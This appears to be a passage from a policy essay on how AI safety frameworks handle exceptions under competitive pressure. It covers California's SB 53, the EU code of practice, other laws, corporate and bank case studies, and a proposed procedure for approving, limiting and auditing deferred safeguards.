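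An employee may be the best source of information about an undisclosed exception. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep their directors informed of the reports. Since failing to follow the framework is a violation, a safety researcher could report an unauthorised waiver even if nothing had gone wrong. An engineer on a product team who learned of the waiver might not have the same protection under the act.

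The weakness of this approach is that each company writes the rule the state judges it by, so a developer with precise commitments is easier to catch breaking them than one with vague commitments. The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required more protection for GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and Meta replaced "Stop" six weeks later. The timing is only weak evidence that the law caused these changes, since Anthropic gave other reasons and both companies faced strong competition. There is also evidence that regulation has improved frameworks. Microsoft attributed its February update, which added harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks, to the laws of California and New York and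 the EU's code.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread across society. The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to give developers a recognised way to comply. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

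A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. It must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its compliance has been materially undermined. It must give reasons for each update in a changelog and send the unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days. It must also send the office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version.

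Outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. For the second exemption, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

This resembles a competitor clause, but its conditions are stricter than OpenAI's. A reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk process or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and safeguards to compare it with its own, and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a careless rival's secret model would not qualify. Developers will most likely use their own previous models as the reference. The exemption for older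 models is the weak point, because some of them reached the market before anyone had assessed them to this standard.

The code therefore rules out even a disclosed exception if it would leave the risk above the developer's own criteria. As in California, the developer can loosen those criteria by amending its framework. But the AI Office would see the amendment within about a week, so it could question the change before a release that was several weeks away. The public sees less than in California, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these would help to assess or reduce the risks.

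### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, so the act treats exceptions much as SB 53 does. The main difference is that developers must report safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

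Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that early proposals in California would also have required third-party audits, but the legislature left them out of the final law. An auditor with access to internal records can find an exception that the developer never disclosed and no employee reported. But the finding may come late. If departures occur at random through the year, an annual audit begins about six months after the average departure, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Audits also work best when the framework is specific. An auditor can check whether a refusal test reached 80%, but can do much less to verify a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

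### What a breach costs

How much a fine matters to a developer depends on what the developer gains by releasing a model early. The table expresses the maximum fines in terms of revenue for two hypothetical companies, one just large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply and one with revenue of $40 billion a year.

| Maximum fine | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $40 billion a year |
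|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 18 hours of revenue | 13 minutes |
| New York, $3 million for a repeat violation | 53 hours | 39 minutes |
| EU, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | At least 11 days | 11 days |

An early release adds only part of a company's revenue. If a new model increased the larger company's revenue by 10%, releasing it 30 days before its safeguards were ready would bring in an extra $329 million. A single Californian fine would be 0.3% of that, so it would not deter the company even if the fine were certain. The maximum EU fine would be $1.2 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the extra revenue if the chance of paying it were above about 27%. The break-even chance would be lower after subtracting the cost of running the model from the extra revenue.

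The EU can also restrict a model or order a developer to withdraw it, which could cost far more than the fine. In California, the fine is probably less important than the lawsuit behind it, which can make internal records public, alarm customers and investors, and lead to further claims. These effects are hard to predict and do the most harm to a company that depends on trust.

Little is known yet about how regulators will use these powers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is still undecided. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. As of early December, no regulator appears to have fined a developer for departing from its safety framework.

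### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

These are useful additions on paper, since none of the five frameworks compared above gives a board committee a say in releases and SB 53 does not require an auditor. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it does not forbid exceptions, and a company that abandons it pays no fine. Its value will depend on who appoints the auditors, what records they see and whether they can publish their findings.

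State law could make some of the accord binding. If a large developer wrote the auditor and the committee into its published framework, SB 53 would require it to keep them until it amended the text, and to justify the amendment publicly. A company that falsely claimed to have an effective auditor could also violate the ban on misleading statements.

### Whether a common minimum removes the pressure

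A legal minimum weakens the argument that a company must make exceptions to its rules or lose business to rivals. If every developer must pass the same test before releasing a dangerous model, a company that waits until it passes falls less far behind its rivals. The laws described here require developers to publish a framework, keep to it and make reports, but they do not yet set a common test, so each developer decides how much protection is enough. Two companies can both obey SB 53 while one requires far stronger safeguards, and the stricter company is still at a competitive disadvantage.

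A common standard would leave some competitive pressure in place. A company that exceeded the standard could still lose customers to those that only just met it, and so would have a reason to do only the minimum. Companies would also lobby whoever could relax the standard. All airliner makers faced the same rule on crew alerts, yet Boeing obtained an exception from the FAA and later an extension from Congress. A regulator that hears requests from every developer can at least compare them and refuse to accept one company's exception as grounds for another's.

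A single developer beyond the law's reach could lower the standard for companies the law covers. The EU can act against any company that sells a model there, wherever the company is based, and California can reach foreign developers that do business in the state. But neither can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. If a developer in another country releases a powerful open-weight model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind can treat its own similar model as adding little risk, and Microsoft can lower its own model's rating. Both would still be following their frameworks, so SB 53 would not stop them.

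A minimum is still useful. If the outside developer is six months behind, safeguards at the leading companies keep the most dangerous capabilities from most attackers for that long, which gives defenders time to repair software or prepare for biological threats. Some dangers also depend little on what others do. A company that loses control of its own model causes a new accident even if a foreign rival has run the same risk, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax safeguards against losing control.

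## Designing an exception procedure that holds under competition

Countrywide, NASA and the FAA all had written procedures for granting exceptions, with named approvers and a requirement to give reasons. All three still allowed exceptions that proved dangerous or hard to defend. An organisation therefore needs to know which features of a procedure still work when competition makes exceptions hard to refuse.

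### The cases side by side

| Case | Route | Competitive reason | Who objected | Who decided | Who was told | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide, 2005–07 | Exceptions and wider guidelines | Matching any product a rival offered | Some executives; the chief risk officer, over loans the chief executive favoured | Lending and pricing staff, on executives' instructions | Investors knew that exceptions existed, but not how many | Near-collapse and sale in 2008 |
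| Washington Mutual, to 2008 | Exceptions, by its risk officers' account | None established | Two successive chief risk officers | Mortgage managers | Senior managers, later a director | Regulators closed the bank |
| Space shuttle boosters, 1985–86 | Waivers, then a reversal of the engineers' advice | A major customer and its schedule; no proven link to a rival | Thiokol's engineers | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Senior launch officials did not hear of the objections | The loss of Challenger |
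| 737 MAX crew alerts, 2013–14 | Exception from the regulator | Cost, delay and pilot training, in a race with Airbus | The FAA had doubts about some of the reasons | The FAA | The FAA, which relied on Boeing's case | Still in force, with additions that Congress ordered |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Shortened testing | Launching before a Google event, according to press reports | Staff who spoke to reporters | OpenAI's executives | The public, through newspapers | The release |
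| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | A loose reading of the rule on halting development | None given | Nobody known | OpenAI's leaders | The public learned the decision, but not the safety advisers' recommendation | Unresolved; OpenAI is still revising its framework |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Rewriting the policy | Rivals would continue if Anthropic paused | Outside critics | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, through the new text | Still in force |

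In most of these cases, the people who decided were also responsible for sales, a schedule or a product. The FAA had nothing to sell, but it relied on the applicant for much of its information. When technical staff objected, they often failed to reach anyone both able and willing to stop the decision. None of the departures is known to have ended because of an expiry date or scheduled review.

The cases differ most in how openly people cited competition. Countrywide made matching its rivals a strategy, while the argument the night before the Challenger launch was about how cold would affect the rubber seals. A procedure that only screened out requests mentioning a competitor would have stopped many of Countrywide's exceptions but missed Thiokol's reversal. The AI companies also published more than the others, so critics could dispute their decisions within weeks.

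Most of these cases attracted attention because something went wrong or because critics complained, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose half of all lenders match their rivals' loosest terms, and that doing so doesn't affect whether a lender fails. Half of the failed lenders will still have matched those terms, so an investigator who studies only failures will keep finding the practice. Investigators also look for ignored warnings after an accident, but rarely count the warnings people ignored before a safe flight.

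### Evidence from banks

Studies of banks avoid part of this problem by comparing banks that did well with banks that did badly. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk function on six points:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
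- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

Their main measure, tail risk, was a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk that was 5.4% lower in the simplest comparison, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. That would reduce a 4.7% loss to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a modest improvement. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans.

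A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a stronger risk officer, so the officer need not be the cause. There is some evidence for this, since the banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions afterwards and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. To get closer to the cause, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after that crisis. The link between a higher score and lower tail risk remained. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, but that separating their effect from that of the risk function was very difficult.

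*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares US banks by whom their chief risk officer reported to. The study covered 372 banks but had reporting lines for only about 85, mostly larger ones. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. The study had no valid instrument for separating cause from correlation, so a more careful board may explain both the reporting line and the result.

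Simply having a risk officer on the executive board, or a risk committee, made little measurable difference in their data. They also cite international studies in which banks with more independent or more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, though a study of about 300 US banks found that those with more independent boards did better. One explanation for the worse results is that some boards had pushed for the risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Telling the board about exceptions will therefore do little good if directors care mainly about growth.

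Ellul and Yerramilli report that bank supervisors in the Senior Supervisors Group reached a similar view in 2008, suggesting that institutions with stronger risk functions had fared better in the first months of the financial crisis. They also cite research in which lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers made mortgages that defaulted less often. The mortgage research is closer to the question of exceptions, but none of these studies compared risk officers who could block a decision with those who could only advise, so the case for a veto rests more on reasoning and individual episodes.

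### Who may grant an exception, and who may stop one

An exception should need approval from someone who is responsible for the safeguard and gains nothing from the launch. NASA created its technical authorities for this reason. In BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, says banks should give the chief risk officer enough stature, independence and resources, as well as access to the board. It also says the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. The rule on dismissal is especially useful under competition, because a chief executive who could fire the officer might use that threat to get an exception approved without having to overrule them.

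The drawback of an approver without a sales target is that they lose little by refusing and may know less about the product than the team that built it. Teams can also get around the approver by splitting a large request into small ones that a junior colleague can sign, or by trying a second approver after the first refuses. A single register listing every earlier request for the same model would expose both tactics.

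A reasonable compromise between an advisory role and an absolute veto is to let the risk officer's refusal stand until the board's risk committee overturns it in writing. A chief executive can overrule an officer who only advises, and nobody can correct a bad refusal if the veto is absolute. Under the compromise, the product head could appeal to the committee, but the chief executive could not settle the matter alone. Appeals would take days, and the officer's refusals would be only advisory in practice if the committee always sided with management.

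Managers can avoid an appeal by persuading the officer to withdraw the refusal, much as Thiokol's managers did with their head of engineering. The officer should therefore file a recommendation before discussing the request with commercial managers, and the company should keep that first version. An officer who later changes position would have to explain which new fact justified the change.

### Written grounds and compensating controls

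Banks have long documented exceptions. The OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, describes the usual practice in its guidance to examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026). The lender records the exception when it approves the loan, generally with a justification or mitigating factors, and the person or committee named in the policy approves the exception. The OCC tells examiners not to criticise a loan merely because it is an exception, since a properly justified one often carries acceptable risk.

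A rival's conduct should affect the decision on an exception only as far as it changes the risk. The request form could have one box for what that conduct shows about the risk and another for what the company would lose by waiting. The approver would base the decision on the first box and use the second to judge how much pressure the team was under.

People will sometimes present a commercial reason as a technical one. The company can make this harder by asking on the request form whether the team would have made the request if no rival had released anything. Staff may also record less than they know because a court may later read their written reasons. Requiring test results and dates as well as opinions can reduce this problem.

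A compensating control should reduce the same danger as the missing safeguard. Staff should test it before the exception begins, because a control can create problems of its own. On the shuttle boosters, for example, a stronger leak test damaged the putty protecting the seals. Only new or strengthened protections should count, since a company could otherwise list ones it already had.

### Expiry dates and a cap on the total

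Without an end date, an exception becomes a permanent change that nobody approved as permanent. Many of NASA's shuttle waivers became permanent this way. For software, the company can enforce the date by having its servers withdraw access on the last day unless the safeguard is working. This may cut off paying customers, so the team should warn them at the start.

The obvious way to get around an expiry date is to keep extending the exception. Each extension should require new evidence and a more senior approver, and the policy should set a maximum total length for the exception. If the safeguard still doesn't work when the exception reaches that maximum, the team must withdraw the product or ask the board to change the rule openly.

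The OCC warns that exceptions can add significantly to a portfolio's risk even when each has good mitigating factors. A cap on total exceptions addresses this risk, which can't be seen from any single request. According to the OCC, banks commonly limit exceptions as a percentage of the loan portfolio and of capital, and it describes limits as a way to "maintain credit discipline in a competitive environment". Some banks also track exceptions by loan officer, broker or dealer.

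An AI developer releases too few models for a percentage limit on exceptions to mean much. It could instead limit how many exceptions are open at once, with a lower limit for any one model. This will sometimes block a sensible request because earlier, less useful exceptions are still open. Teams may also bundle several exceptions into one request, so the company should count each affected safeguard separately.

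### Who hears about it

The Financial Stability Board wants chief executives to have a policy for notifying both the board and the supervisor of serious limit breaches. It also found that directors who approve a bank's statement of risk appetite tend to understand it better than directors who receive or note it. The board's risk committee should therefore hear about a serious exception before it takes effect and record a decision. Smaller exceptions can go into a monthly list, because directors who receive forty notices a week will stop reading them. Management can still hide a bad case in that list, so the risk officer should write it and present it without the chief executive in the room.

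Publishing exceptions lets outsiders check whether a company applies its rules consistently, but it also reveals to attackers which safeguard is missing. A developer could immediately publish the number of exceptions and each one's grounds, duration and type of safeguard, then add details after the exception ends. Rivals may cite the figures to justify relaxing their own rules, or a company may describe its grounds so vaguely that nobody can dispute them. Fixed categories of grounds, including one for competitors' conduct, would make such vagueness harder. California's SB 53 would require large developers to follow the procedure if they wrote it into their published frameworks.

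A later review tests whether the approver's judgement was sound. The OCC recommends periodically comparing loans made as exceptions with other loans. The review should also include refused requests, since rivals' experience may show that the rule is too strict. Internal auditors are well suited to this work, provided they report to the board and did not advise on the original requests.

### Closing the other routes

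Managers can easily avoid a strict exception procedure if raising the limit, changing the measure or rewriting the policy takes less effort than seeking an exception. The OCC tells examiners to assess the effect on risk when a bank revises its policy in response to the number of exceptions. It also counts a borrower's breach of a loan condition as an exception even if the bank has waived the condition.

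Changes to how risk is measured need technical checks. The Financial Stability Board makes the chief risk officer responsible for the integrity of risk measurement and asks internal auditors to assess the measurement techniques. It also advises against limits that are "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". Following that advice would help prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

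An AI developer could use one test for all these changes. Before adopting a new threshold, method or text, it would apply the new version to every decision from the past year and to every model due in the next six months. If any result changed from "not allowed" to "allowed", the change would need the same approval, written grounds and notice as an exception. The test includes future models because a company can amend a rule before anyone requests an exception. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment might still have been adopted under this test, but the company would have had to record which model benefited.

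The cost is that the company will correct bad rules more slowly. It can exempt changes that only add protection.

### A request to defer a safeguard

Suppose an AI developer requires an automated filter that blocks attempts to get help with serious cyberattacks. A rival has just released a comparable model. The developer's model is ready but the filter is not, and the head of product asks to defer the filter for 30 days. Waiting for the filter would cost $40 million in sales.

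Under a weak procedure, the head of product emails the chief executive to say that the rival has already launched, and mentions the $40 million. The safety team advises against the release, but the chief executive approves it, noting that the model already refuses most harmful requests. On day 30 the filter is still blocking too many legitimate customers, and the engineers have moved on to the next model. The chief executive extends the exception by email. The board learns of it two months later from one line in a quarterly summary.

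Under a strong procedure, the risk officer first asks what the filter would prevent. Tests show that the model alone stops 90% of attacks and that the filter would raise this to 99%. If attackers make 1,000 attempts in 30 days, about 100 will succeed without the filter and about 10 with it.

The rival's release matters because attackers who fail on one model can try the other. The officer's team runs the same attacks on the rival's model, which stops 97% of them. Assume that everyone who fails on the developer's model tries the rival's once, with the same chance of success as anyone else. With the filter, 10 attacks succeed on the developer's model and about 30 on the rival's. Without it, the figures are 100 and 27. Deferring the filter therefore adds about 87 successful attacks, and the rival's release does almost nothing to excuse the deferral.

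If the rival's model stopped only 20%, the totals would be 802 successful attacks with the filter and 820 without it, so deferral would add 18. The argument about rivals would then be a serious one, though 18 more successful attacks could still be far too many if each could shut down a hospital.

With the rival at 97%, the officer refuses the request but allows the developer to sell the model for 30 days to 200 businesses whose identities it has checked, while staff review suspicious use. The officer expects these customers to account for 20 of the 1,000 attempts, so about two would succeed even without the staff reviews. The developer keeps perhaps $10 million of the $40 million. The board's risk committee learns of the decision the same day, and access ends automatically on day 31 unless the filter is running.

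The head of product can appeal to the committee, which may decide that $30 million is too much to lose. It would then have to state in writing that it accepts about 87 extra successful attacks. The figures are uncertain, and a product team under pressure could choose favourable ones, which is a reason for the risk officer's staff to run the tests instead.

### Reading a year's register

Suppose the same developer's register for one year lists 24 requests, 15 of which teams filed in the week before a launch. The risk officer granted 22 requests and later extended nine of them, six for the same filter.

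| Entry | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 24 granted (92%) | Teams drop weak requests before filing them | The officer refuses almost nothing | Have a second reviewer decide a sample without seeing the launch dates or the first decision |
| 9 of 22 extended (41%) | The first deadlines were unrealistic | Temporary exceptions are becoming permanent | Compare the work done before and after the first deadline |
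| 6 extensions for one filter | The requirement is impractical | Nobody has funded the work | Ask the engineers what they lack |
| 15 requests in launch week | Testing finishes late | Teams use the deadline as pressure | Check when each team first knew of the problem |

The register also shows how much of the year the company spent outside its rules. If each exception lasted 30 days and each extension added another 30, they total 930 days, or about two and a half exceptions open on an average day. A committee that approved them one at a time might never have noticed this, or that some exceptions overlapped on the same model.

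A year without an incident would be weak evidence that the exceptions were safe, because 22 are too few to reveal a small chance of disaster. Banks can compare thousands of loans, but an AI developer would have to rely more on near misses, blocked attacks and tests of what the missing safeguard would have caught.

An empty register would also call for questions. The OCC warns that having no exceptions may mean that a policy is too broad. If the developer relaxed the filter requirement in January and received only eight requests the next year, the drop would not show whether its models had become safer.

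### Emergencies, unrecorded departures and timid risk staff

A procedure with written grounds, tests and appeals could be dangerously slow. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a released model, and the repair would normally need five days of testing. An on-call risk officer should be able to shorten the testing immediately, for at most 72 hours, and should tell the committee the same day. Withdrawing a model or adding a safeguard should not need an exception.

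The policy has to define an emergency narrowly, as a situation in which waiting would endanger people. A rival's launch or lost sales would not qualify. An executive could still argue that the public is safer if a careful company stays ahead, as Anthropic does when it argues against pausing alone. But that argument concerns the company's whole strategy, so the board should consider it openly and not through a procedure meant for urgent repairs.

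Strictness can also lead people to hide departures from the rules, as it did with the loan officers whom Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied. An AI team might similarly rerun a safety test until it gets a good score, or mislabel a release as a limited trial. The best defence is to handle honest requests for exceptions quickly. Teams have less reason to hide a departure if the risk officer answers ordinary requests within two working days.

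Auditors can then look for exceptions that teams did not report. The OCC is not greatly concerned by an isolated exception that bank staff missed, but it expects examiners to find the cause when there are many. If auditors check 20 of a developer's 100 release decisions at random and find two unrecorded departures, the best estimate is ten in total, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to more than 25. If this estimate rises after the company tightens its procedure, that would be a sign that teams under pressure were bypassing the procedure instead of requesting exceptions.

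A veto may also change how risk staff behave. An adviser can object freely, because someone else decides. An officer with a veto takes the blame for each lost sale, and so may refuse only the worst cases. Another officer may refuse nearly everything to avoid blame for an accident. The right of appeal helps with both problems, because the officer's refusal is no longer final. The power to approve a smaller release, as in the filter case, also gives the officer a middle option.

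The board should use later reviews of granted and refused requests to judge the officer on both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Protection from dismissal is most valuable in good years. Aebi and colleagues note that a risk officer who restrains a bank during a boom may leave its shareholders with lower returns than competitors', which is hard to explain to investors. Ellul (2015) concluded in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that a strong risk function can restrain extreme risks when it fits the bank's business model and culture. Even an officer with every formal power will find it hard to keep refusing requests if the directors who hear appeals regard each refusal as a failure to compete.
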